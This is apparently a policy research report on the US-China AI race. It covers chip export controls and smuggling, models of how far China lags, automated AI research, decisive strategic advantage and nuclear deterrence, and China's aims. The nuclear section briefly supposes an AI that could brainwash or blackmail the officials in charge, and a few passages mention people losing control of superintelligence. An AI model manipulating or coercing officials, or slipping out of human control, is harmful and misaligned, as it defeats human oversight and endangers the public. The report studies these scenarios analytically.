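In December 2025, after meeting Xi, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. The formal rule, issued in January 2026, limited sales to China to half the number of chips sold to American customers and required independent testing in the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The government also took a 25% tariff when the chips passed through the country. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* attributes the decision to a worry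 that a total ban was speeding up the development of China's own chip industry. Officials hoped to slow that development by selling China the older H200 while withholding the newer Blackwell chips.

The sales surprised both supporters and critics. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing withheld permission for large imports, and by November 2026 about 600,000 H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia still sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University, quoted in The Vanguard's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), said that China had already been refusing most deliveries.

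Meanwhile, Chinese companies were using chips in other countries. The 2023 rules did not expressly prohibit data centres abroad from renting computing power to Chinese customers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced chips as a result. Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, planning to take the finished models home. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have sorted importing countries into three tiers, but no one enforced it.

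On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Its rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit equals about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A frontier developer needs far more. The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that DeepSeek was using several thousand of the more powerful Blackwell chips for a single model.

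The rule may be open to legal challenge. The department claims that its 2023 rules already prohibited such rentals, but it had earlier advised that the controls did not cover selling computing power as a service. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the department had lobbied Congress for a new law, apparently because it thought it needed one.

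#### Did the controls slow China?

The strongest evidence that the controls work is how little computing power China has. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips. It also estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the largest American one. The controls also seem to hurt Chinese companies. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said that the November rule "sets everyone back in China", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

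The controls cannot explain the whole gap, because American companies also spend more. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cites public reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American companies did. The controls caused some of that difference by blocking purchases, but no one can say how many more chips Chinese companies would have bought in an open market.

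The controls also appear to have encouraged Chinese chipmakers. Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips rose from $340 million in late 2023 to $4.73 billion in late 2025, according to the consultancy Futurum's *Escape Velocity*. American policy is not the only cause of this growth, because Beijing's own import limits add to the demand for domestic chips. DeepSeek adapted V4 to run on Huawei's chips, and the delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a model entirely on chips of its own design. But Huawei still produces far less computing power than Nvidia, and the gap is likely to widen. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that even if Huawei made four million AI chips in 2027, it would produce only 2% of Nvidia's computing power that year, down from 5% in 2025.

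Evasion has weakened the controls more than domestic production has. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into China, about a third of all China's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure combines two estimates, one based on indictments and press investigations of missing chips, adjusted for undetected cases, and the other on the number of dealers in China and how much each sold.

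That range is wide mainly because it depends on a guess about what share of smuggling the authorities and journalists discover. The median assumption is a quarter. Even the known cases are uncertain, because prosecutors have not yet proved most of them in court. In the largest case, they alleged that smugglers diverted $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers, but specified only $510 million worth that had reached China. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that traces illicit trade, could document only 50 diverted shipments, worth about $13.4 million.

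An H200 has about the same raw computing power as an H100, so the chips Beijing was holding back in Hong Kong had nearly as much computing power as those smugglers were estimated to have brought in over several years.

In November 2026 UnemploymentLabs, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, offered a new kind of evidence about which chips Chinese AI models were trained on. Before training begins, software fills a model with random numbers, and their arrangement depends on how many processing units the chip has. Some of these numbers survive training almost unchanged, so the group compared them with the numbers that different chips would produce. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) reports that six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell chips, which American companies may not export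 to China without a licence.

For one DeepSeek model, a Blackwell chip reproduced 461 of the 469 rows of numbers DePue tested, while an H100 did not reproduce them, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026). No outside group has fully repeated the tests on physical chips. A match shows only which hardware prepared the model for training, and the companies could have rented the chips legally abroad. The newest models tested from Alibaba, Zhipu and Tencent matched the older Hopper chips.

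The evidence suggests that the export controls have denied China a good deal of computing power, that smuggling and foreign rentals have made up part of the shortfall, and that Chinese factories have so far made up little of it. How much this affects the national lead depends on how many months of lead a given advantage in computing power provides.

### A simple model of the lag

A short calculation gives a rough answer. Suppose that a model's capability depends on effective compute, the amount of computing used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The computing used for training grows *g* times a year in both countries, and shared algorithmic progress multiplies its effect by *a* each year. The leader's effective compute therefore grows *g* × *a* times a year. If the rival has *R* times less compute, its lag *L*, in years, is the time that the leader took to grow by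 a factor of *R*:

(*g* × *a*)^*L* = *R*, so *L* = ln *R* / ln(*g* × *a*).

With *R* = 5, *g* = 5 and *a* = 3, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the lag is ln 5 / ln 15 ≈ 0.59 years, or about seven months.

This is close to the measured lag, but the inputs are so uncertain that the agreement is weak evidence for the model. Epoch AI's shares of 72% and 10% imply an *R* of about seven. A growth rate of 5 also looks hard to sustain, because Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of only about 2.5 a year since 2024. Training compute could grow faster than that only if developers devoted an ever larger share of their chips to a single model.

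The model also treats each country as one developer. The AI Futures Project expected China to trail by only three to six months despite a fivefold American advantage, because both countries divide their chips among many companies. It estimated that OpenAI had 5–10% of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1%. If China pooled its chips in one project and America did not, *R* could fall sharply without China acquiring any new chips.

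Finally, the calculation assumes that both countries learn of every algorithmic improvement at once, and it leaves out distillation and theft. The table relaxes some of these assumptions, one at a time, from the starting case.

| Case | Lag |
|---|---|
| Starting case: *R* = 5, *g* = 5, *a* = 3 | 7 months |
| The rival has seven times less compute | 9 months |
| Training compute grows 2.5 times a year in both countries | 10 months |
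| New algorithms reach the rival a year late | 12 months |
| Sharing stops, and the rival's own algorithms improve twofold a year | 11 months after two years, and rising |
| The rival's compute grows 2.5 times a year while the leader's grows 5 times | 13 months after two years, and rising |
| The rival has 100 times less compute | 20 months |

A one-off disadvantage adds a fixed number of months to a country's lag, while slower growth makes the lag longer every year, so lasting limits on chip supply could matter more than the present shortage. The last row also shows why most countries have little reason to train their own frontier models. A country with a hundredth of America's compute would be 20 months behind if it trained its own, but it can download a much more recent Chinese model.

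Under the same formula, doubling China's compute would shorten its lag by about three months, and halving it would lengthen the lag by the same amount. If smuggled chips make up a third of China's compute, removing all of them would lengthen the lag by about two months. Letting in the 600,000 chips held in Hong Kong would shorten it by at most about a month. These effects are modest compared with the uncertainty in the measured lead, but policies that keep China's chip supply growing more slowly than America's would have a larger effect over time.

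### Research that stays inside the company

The lead would grow faster if AI systems took over AI research and their developers kept the results to themselves. Rivals now learn a company's new methods from its papers, released models and departing staff. A company that automated its research could have few people who understood its useful discoveries and no reason to publish them. It might also reserve the model behind those discoveries for internal use, which would prevent rivals from distilling it.

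Suppose algorithms in the leading country start improving tenfold a year while the rival's keep improving threefold, and everything else stays as in the starting case.

| Years since the split | Lag | Leader's advantage in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 months | 5 times |
| 1 | 9 months | 17 times |
| 2 | 12 months | 56 times |
| 3 | 16 months | 185 times |

The lead a little more than doubles in months but grows 37-fold in effective compute, because the leader gets much more done each month. The tenfold rate is only an illustration, and automated research might run short of chips for experiments long before reaching it.

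Automating AI research would not by itself lengthen the lead. If the new algorithms reached both countries at once, the starting lag would shrink from seven months to five. The rival might also steal the model that does the research, or automate its own research, although it would have fewer chips to run the automated researchers on. Keeping such a model private would also be expensive, because the company would give up some of the revenue that pays for its chips.

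## Could a lead in AI become decisive?

A lead in AI could become decisive if AI took over AI research, progress sped up sharply, and the leading country used its larger lead before rivals caught up. AI already helps developers do research, but an estimate published in September 2026 suggests that this help is still too weak for progress to keep accelerating by itself. Even with a very large lead, a country would have to overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons, which make them dangerous to attack however far behind they are in technology.

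### The argument in four steps

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the idea of a decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014), defining it as technological and other advantages large enough to allow "complete world domination". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses this definition to argue that the prize of an AI race is less certain than it looks. Bostrom's standard is much higher than having the strongest army or the largest economy, since the United States has had both for decades without being able to dictate to Russia or China.

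The case that AI could meet this standard runs as follows:

1. AI systems take over the research that improves AI.
2. Each generation builds the next one sooner, so progress accelerates.
3. A lead of a few months becomes a large gap in capability.
4. The leading country turns the gap into military or economic dominance.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known military version of this argument in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that "superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage" and thought the survival of the free world would be at stake. Rendall and colleagues list him among the writers who worry that AI could find and destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. Either would remove the threat of nuclear retaliation, the main thing that stops a stronger country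 from imposing its will on a nuclear-armed one.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a slight lead would be decisive. They imagine AI passing through numbered levels of capability, where a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not necessarily one at level 29. The argument therefore depends on AI progress accelerating enough to open a wide gap before the rival can respond.

The rival could respond by stealing the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate AI companies' security at two or three on a five-point scale, where five means a company can withstand the best-resourced government hackers. They conclude that a huge lead is unlikely while theft remains possible. But a stolen model would fall behind as the leader developed better ones. If capability doubled every month, the copy would be half as capable as the leader's newest model a month after the theft,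 so the rival would have to keep stealing or use the copy to speed up its own research.

Officials would have little time to decide whether the argument was right. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a crisis exercise at RAND, an American research organisation. In the scenario, participants advised the president after learning first that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and then that an American company claimed to have reached it already. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even though it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Participants wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether such an advantage would last.

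### Has AI begun to speed up its own development?

AI companies report that their models do a growing share of their research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. *Research acceleration*, published by OpenAI the same month, announced an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it, and Help Net Security reported that when OpenAI's agents succeeded at tasks of four to eight hours, they had needed human intervention more than half the time.

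How much AI speeds up the work depends on more than the share it does. If researchers still had to do the other 74% at their old pace, giving 26% to AI would make the whole job at most 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. The gain could be larger if AI also did useful work that no one had time for before, or smaller if researchers had to spend time checking its output.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) proposes a better test, which is whether progress would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding researchers and chips. If it would, the acceleration is self-sustaining.

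Their basic model concerns the efficiency of the algorithms used to build AI. Higher efficiency affects later research in two ways. It changes how hard the next improvement is to find, and it makes AI more capable, so that AI contributes more to the search. Economists measure such effects with elasticities, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Progress is self-sustaining if

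*d* + *r* × *c* > 1,

where *d* is the direct effect of efficiency on the rate of new improvements, *r* is the effect of AI capability on that rate, and *c* is the effect of efficiency on capability.

Suppose *d* = 0.4, *r* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.8. The total is 0.8, so a 1% gain in efficiency raises the rate of new improvements by only 0.8%, and growth gradually slows. If AI became more useful in research and *r* rose to 0.9, the total would be 1.12 and growth would speed up.

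Automating all AI research would not guarantee an intelligence explosion. If each improvement makes the next one much harder to find, research could slow down even with AI doing all of it. The mathematician I. J. Good was more certain in 1965, when he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion because it could design even better machines.

Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate how close AI is to self-sustaining progress. They calculate that each additional point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% for progress to sustain itself. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, gains of 9% a point would compound to make research about 3.3 times as productive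 after a year (1.09¹⁴), compared with 7.1 times at 15% a point.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but that it appears to be getting stronger and could cross the threshold soon. They call the calculation rough. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model, and no company publishes how much computing it uses to run AI researchers. Because these inputs are so uncertain, the gap between 9% and 15% is weak evidence that the threshold is far away.

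Progress can also accelerate without passing this test, because the supply of researchers and chips is growing. Frontier companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Better models also bring in revenue that pays for more chips. The calculation leaves out this economic loop, which Cunningham and colleagues expect to be slower.

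#### Bottlenecks

Automated researchers would still need chips for their experiments. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If good ideas are useless without experiments to test them, a company that multiplied its researchers a hundredfold without adding chips would mostly have more researchers waiting to run experiments.

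AI may also improve some parts of the process and not others. Suppose that building a model has two stages that each use one unit of resources, and AI cuts one of them to a hundredth of a unit. The total falls from 2 units to 1.01, so overall efficiency does not quite double, and improving that stage further could save at most another 0.01 units. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind, in which progress is rapid until it reaches a part of the work that AI cannot yet do.

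Acceleration could also be limited to certain fields. AI learns most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, coding and algorithm tuning. A country might therefore make very fast progress in AI research without improving as quickly at detecting submarines or running factories.

### From months to a capability gap

As with the cyber tasks, if a measure of capability doubles every *T* months and the rival is *L* months behind, the leader's score is 2^(*L*/*T*) times the rival's. The table gives this ratio for a range of lags, including the current estimates of four to nine months.

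| Rival's lag | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 4 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 11 | 128 |
| 9 months | 4.8 | 23 | 512 |

With a four-month lag, shortening the doubling time from four months to one raises the ratio between the leader and the follower from 2 to 16. But if the lag also shrinks to one month, the ratio stays at 2.

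Whether the lag shrinks depends on why China is behind. If China always needs four months to reproduce an American method, the lag stays at four months, but the capability gap widens as progress accelerates. If China trails only because it lacks chips, and new algorithms reach both countries at once, faster progress shortens the lag. The lead is most dangerous if only the United States accelerates, because the lag itself then grows.

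A high ratio also does not give the leader more time. If the lag is fixed at four months, the rival reaches the leader's present capability in four months, whether the ratio is 2 or 16. The leader would have to build and deploy something decisive before the rival could build a defence against it.

#### Why these are not ratios of power

The size of the ratio depends on the measure. On the AISI trend, a four-month lag means the leader's AI can handle tasks 1.8 times as long as the follower's can. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, the same lag gives the leader about 2.5 times as much. On Epoch's index, it is 5 points out of roughly 160, or 3%. These figures don't show which measure, if any, corresponds to strength in a war.

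Military power also depends on much besides AI. If a weapon takes one year to design and four to build and test, an AI that designs 16 times as fast cuts the total from five years to just over four, making the whole process about 1.2 times as fast.

A small ratio could still matter a great deal if it carried the leader past a threshold, such as finding submarines that no one could find before. Pruet and colleagues contrast AI that improves gradually as developers add resources with AI that improves abruptly. They also describe a "spiky" form with extraordinary ability in a few areas, such as cybersecurity. A country with spiky AI could have a large advantage in those areas and very little elsewhere.

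### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, explores whether the country leading in AI could become dominant through economic growth alone, without attacking other countries or breaking international norms. Forethought calls these ideas speculative.

Today a country cannot quickly turn extra output into extra workers. With AGI and capable robots, it could. More output would pay for more AI and robot labour, which would produce more output, and growth would get faster as the economy got larger. Forethought illustrates this with the equation

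*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is time and *k* sets the speed of the feedback. Under this equation, an economy that is 50% larger also grows 50% faster.

Suppose a leading bloc starts with 60 units of output and everyone else has 40. If *k* is 0.001 and *t* is in years, the bloc grows at first by 6% a year and the others by 4%.

| Years | Leading bloc | Rest of the world | Leading bloc's share |
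|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The equation gives the leading bloc infinite output shortly before year 17, so it cannot describe a real economy for long. But it shows how a modest head start could lead to dominance if larger economies grew faster. If both economies grew at the same constant rate, the shares would stay at 60% and 40%.

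The bloc in this example produces more than half of world output, which matters because countries trade. The United States produces about a quarter, so if the rest of the world traded freely among themselves, they would be the larger unit and would outgrow it. Forethought thinks a lead in AI could raise the American share above half, and points out that Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio between the two would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 73% of world output. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

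#### Would the technology stay at home?

The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that other countries would copy the leader's technology. Its example is an American AI telling German workers how to build better robots in existing German factories. Both sides would profit, and competing American companies would be eager to sell the service. But the robots would then be in Germany, where they could build more robots. To prevent this, the US government would have to block many profitable sales, which could drive customers to Chinese AI companies.

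Cutting off trade would be expensive too, since no country makes everything it needs. Forethought imagines a sudden break that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader might accept the loss if its economy could double within a year, or it might withdraw from trade gradually. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a determined, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. It thinks this would most likely happen if the United States and its allies extended their export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

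A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that even a small nation could outgrow the rest of the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, in an intelligence explosion, because spies and imitators would still work at human speed. This assumes that other countries would neither attack the small nation nor effectively blockade it, which is a strong assumption if that nation is about to become dominant.

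#### How fast could an economy grow?

Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive. It concludes that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence is unwarranted.

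Estimates of how much AI could speed up growth vary widely. Pruet and colleagues cite an Epoch AI model in which world productivity doubles in three years if AGI needs a training run only 2,500 times larger than any so far. In a RAND growth model covering 2025 to 2045, embracing AI agents could make an economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster a year. If only the United States sustained that gain for twenty years, its output would roughly double relative to everyone else's. Its share of world output would rise from 25% to about 41%, a historic change, but the rest of the world combined would still produce more.

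#### Dominance without an intelligence explosion

An economic lead could also grow without self-improving AI. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models a leader and a follower, where the gap in technology and the gap in adoption affect each other. Better AI encourages firms to use more of it, and wider use produces experience and data that improve the AI. Profits from better AI and wider use can pay for more computing power.

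A simplified version leaves out hardware. Suppose that the technology gap would shrink on its own at a rate *a* each year as knowledge spread, and the adoption gap at a rate *b*. Let *β* be the strength with which adoption improves technology, and *ρ* the strength with which technology encourages adoption. The gaps grow when

*β* × *ρ* > *a* × *b*.

If *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.2, their product is 0.06. When *β* and *ρ* are both 0.2, the feedback is 0.04, which is below 0.06, so the follower catches up. When both are 0.3, the feedback is 0.09 and the leader pulls away, even though each gap would close without the other. A lead in either adoption or models could therefore start the process.

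Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different assumptions. In some the follower caught up, and in others a modest lead grew into extreme dominance. The follower did much better when it acted while the gap was small, but even early action did little once an intelligence explosion was under way. The main model assumes that AI can fully replace human labour, that organisations can deploy it reliably and that no one loses control of it. The results therefore show what could happen after those problems were solved, and they don't estimate the probability of dominance.

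### Could AI overcome nuclear deterrence?

A country that produced most of the world's output would still face rivals whose nuclear weapons could destroy its cities. In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, Stanford political scientist James Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to change this. The essay appears in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Fearon uses "AGI" to cover everything from current models to superintelligence.

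Fearon starts from the premise that nuclear weapons let a country devastate an enemy without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. America has thousands more warheads, but they have not enabled it to stop the North Korean programme. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side can win if it cares more.

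For AI to end this situation, it would have to give one country either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence.

#### Submarines and mobile launchers

A disarming strike has to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival can use them. The attacker must find submarines, bombers, truck-mounted missiles and hidden stores of warheads, and then hit them all at almost the same time.

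The arithmetic is harsh. Suppose that a rival has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

At least one launcher would survive nearly two times in three. For a 99% chance of complete success, the attacker would need about a 99.99% chance of destroying each launcher. In practice the failures would not be independent, because a single wrong assumption about a sensor could let many launchers survive at once. Fearon stresses that no one could test such an attack in realistic conditions, so even a superintelligent planner could not reliably estimate its chance of success.

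Better sensors are still a real possibility. Three NATO countries and Russia rely on their missile submarines being hard to find, according to Pruet and colleagues. Researchers are using AI to separate a hull's faint magnetic trace from background noise and to combine different kinds of signal. More sensitive magnetic detectors, spread over large areas, could make submarines much easier to find.

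Fearon expects the defender to respond. It could deploy decoys, keep bombers in the air or hide weapons on the seabed. If the oceans became transparent, a country could put missile submarines in a large lake, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, beyond the reach of the forces that hunt them at sea. He also draws on Edward Geist's argument that decoys and deception can make combining sensor data too complex for any computer.

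#### Missile defence

Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be even harder to achieve than a perfect first strike. An attacker can choose its missiles' routes at random, make them change course unpredictably and surround them with decoys. No computer can predict a random choice without information that the attacker keeps private.

The defender would also have to stop weapons that do not arrive by missile. A rival could smuggle small nuclear devices into the country or release them from undersea drones near its ports. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to travel long distances on its own, apparently in part because of American missile defence. This supports Fearon's view that a country whose deterrent is in danger looks for another way to deliver its weapons.

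#### Command systems

An AI might instead break into the computers and communications that a government uses to order a launch. Fearon proposes isolating these systems more strictly from other networks and protecting the remaining links with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. Even a successful attack might disable the systems only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

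Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge. He finds such an AI fanciful, and adds that if one existed, nuclear weapons might not be among a country's five biggest problems.

#### Replies to the nuclear objection

The argument for a decisive advantage is that AI could advance faster than a defender could deploy Fearon's countermeasures. New submarines take years to build, while an intelligence explosion might produce a new way of finding them within months. The attacker would also need time to manufacture and install a vast number of sensors and weapons, and it would have to succeed everywhere, because the defender needs only a few of its weapons to survive. But the attacker could begin in secret, and Fearon accepts that the speed and effectiveness of the response would depend on politics and organisation.

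An imperfect first strike might also be useful. In the example above, the attacker would expect one of 100 launchers to survive. A leader who expected so much less damage might take greater risks in a crisis and win more of Fearon's auctions. Fearon agrees that AI could improve a first strike's odds of success, but he doubts that a leader would often think a premeditated attack worth the risk, partly because the estimate of one surviving launcher would rest on an untested plan.

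Some writers think that people cannot foresee what a superintelligence would do. Rendall and colleagues suggest that humans speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against certainty, but it does not show that a disarming strike is possible. Fearon had already argued that if superintelligence could do anything the laws of physics allow, no policy could protect against it, and no government, including one's own, could safely be trusted with it.

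His argument also applies only to countries with nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally. A lead in AI could still be decisive against any other country. Nuclear weapons are best at deterring threats to a state's survival, so a lead could also help a nuclear power win a conventional fight over territory that its rival did not consider vital. Fearon gives the example of China using better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, though he expects AI to favour defenders on the whole.

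Governments may act on their fears about what AI can do, whether or not those fears are accurate. In the same RAND collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. Fearon considers this kind of mutual fear a more likely route to nuclear war than a planned attack by a confident leader.

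## Is China racing, and what would it do if it were losing?

China wants to lead the world in AI, but the public evidence does not show an all-out attempt to build superintelligence first. Its leaders might change course if they thought the United States was close to a decisive advantage. They could spend more, seek an agreement, sabotage American projects or, at the extreme, attack the data centres and chip factories those projects need. American nuclear weapons make an open attack very dangerous. Sabotage carries less risk, but it might gain China only a few months.

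### Two readings of China's aims

China's own plans are evidence that it is racing. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national plan to reach a world-leading level in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030. In its 2019 defence white paper, the government predicted a shift towards "intelligent" warfare. American intelligence agencies judged in their March 2025 threat assessment that China had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030.

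Some Chinese companies share American companies' goal of building superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) counts Alibaba among the established companies that explicitly aim for it, and cites a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive had made AGI the company's primary objective.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, disputes the claim that China is racing to reach superintelligence and turn it into lasting dominance. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a 2026 book chapter that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He does not deny that China competes in AI, and he thinks it plausible that AI could one day let the leading country keep its advantage indefinitely. He mainly disputes what Americans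 say about China's behaviour.

Ó hÉigeartaigh developed the argument with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim in *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), which treats technology companies and their leaders as power brokers in the supposed race. Rendall and colleagues draw on both works to argue that much of the lobbying for a race comes from the technology industry. They compare this lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and a narrow interest in confrontation exaggerated a foreign threat. The industry's interest in a race is a reason to check its claims, but does not make them false. The industry's interests also conflict, since Nvidia would earn more if the United States worried less about selling chips to China.

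Rendall and colleagues note that China's AI programme lacks the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that China's leaders do not talk in public as if they were trying to beat America to superintelligence. The second point is weak evidence, because a government with a secret crash programme would also avoid talking about it.

The advantages China has been willing to give up are more informative. A government that expected superintelligence within a few years, and thought it would be decisive, would probably buy every advanced chip it could. Beijing instead withheld permission for large imports of Nvidia's H200, which fits a long campaign for self-sufficiency in chips better than a race to superintelligence. DeepSeek also published the weights of its V4 model in April, which would be strange to allow if China were racing to build a secret weapon. But Beijing could reverse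 its chip policy quickly, and Chinese laboratories are becoming less open.

The 2030 goal fits both readings. A country can lead in AI applications without building superintelligence first, and the "AI Plus" targets concern adoption. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), a Washington research group, reports that members of an expert panel warned against treating the competition as a simple or symmetric race. The two countries may be focusing mainly on different contests.

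Chinese statements about risk also leave the question open. The government's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative called for AI to remain under human control and opposed barriers that stop other countries from developing it. A commentary from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, accepts that "no major power wants to fall behind" but argues that no country can manage the worst risks alone. A Chinese leader could sincerely believe both, as many Americans do.

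### How a belief in a race can start one

If the United States acts on the belief that China is already racing, it could cause China to race. This is an example of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and prompt them to respond in kind. The political scientist Robert Jervis traced the problem to uncertainty, because a government that cannot tell whether a rival's new capability is for defence or attack tends to assume the worst.

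A simple game shows how the belief can become true. The numbers below are invented and measure how good each outcome is for China.

| | United States holds back | United States races |
|---|---|---|
| **China holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **China races** | 2 | 1 |

In this game China prefers mutual restraint, but its worst outcome is holding back while America races. Let *p* be Beijing's estimate of the probability that the United States is racing. Holding back is worth 3(1 − *p*) to China on average, and racing is worth 2(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 2 − *p*. Holding back is better only if *p* is below one-half.

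Speeches about global dominance could push Beijing's estimate above that point. China would then race even though it would have preferred not to, and Americans would see this as the proof they expected. Washington's actions could also lower the estimate. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which a government would not do if it thought winning the race mattered above all else.

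The outcome depends just as much on how valuable winning looks. If Chinese leaders thought beating a restrained America would bring a decisive advantage, the 2 in the table might become a 4. Racing would then be China's best choice whatever the United States did, and reassurance alone would not prevent it. The claim that "whoever wins AI wins" therefore signals to Beijing that America is racing and also makes winning look more valuable.

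### What a losing state would have to believe

China's response to a growing American lead would depend on what its leaders thought superintelligence could do. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines, and each would give a trailing state a different reason to act.

- Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much human work but does not let one country overpower the others. Falling behind would be costly and survivable, so China could keep investing and copying.
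- Under the dominance doctrine, the first country to build superintelligence can cheaply neutralise everyone else's defences. China would have a strong reason to stop the United States before it got there.
- Under the extinction doctrine, people lose control of superintelligence whoever builds it. China would have a reason to stop the American project and also to stop its own, which makes an agreement easier to imagine.

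American advocates of racing mostly hold the dominance doctrine, so they have to expect resistance. Leopold Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer China a deal once an American victory is certain. China would accept rules against the spread of superintelligence in return for a share of the benefits and a guarantee that America would not interfere in Chinese affairs. In a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, he says he wants to avoid "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage Western projects.

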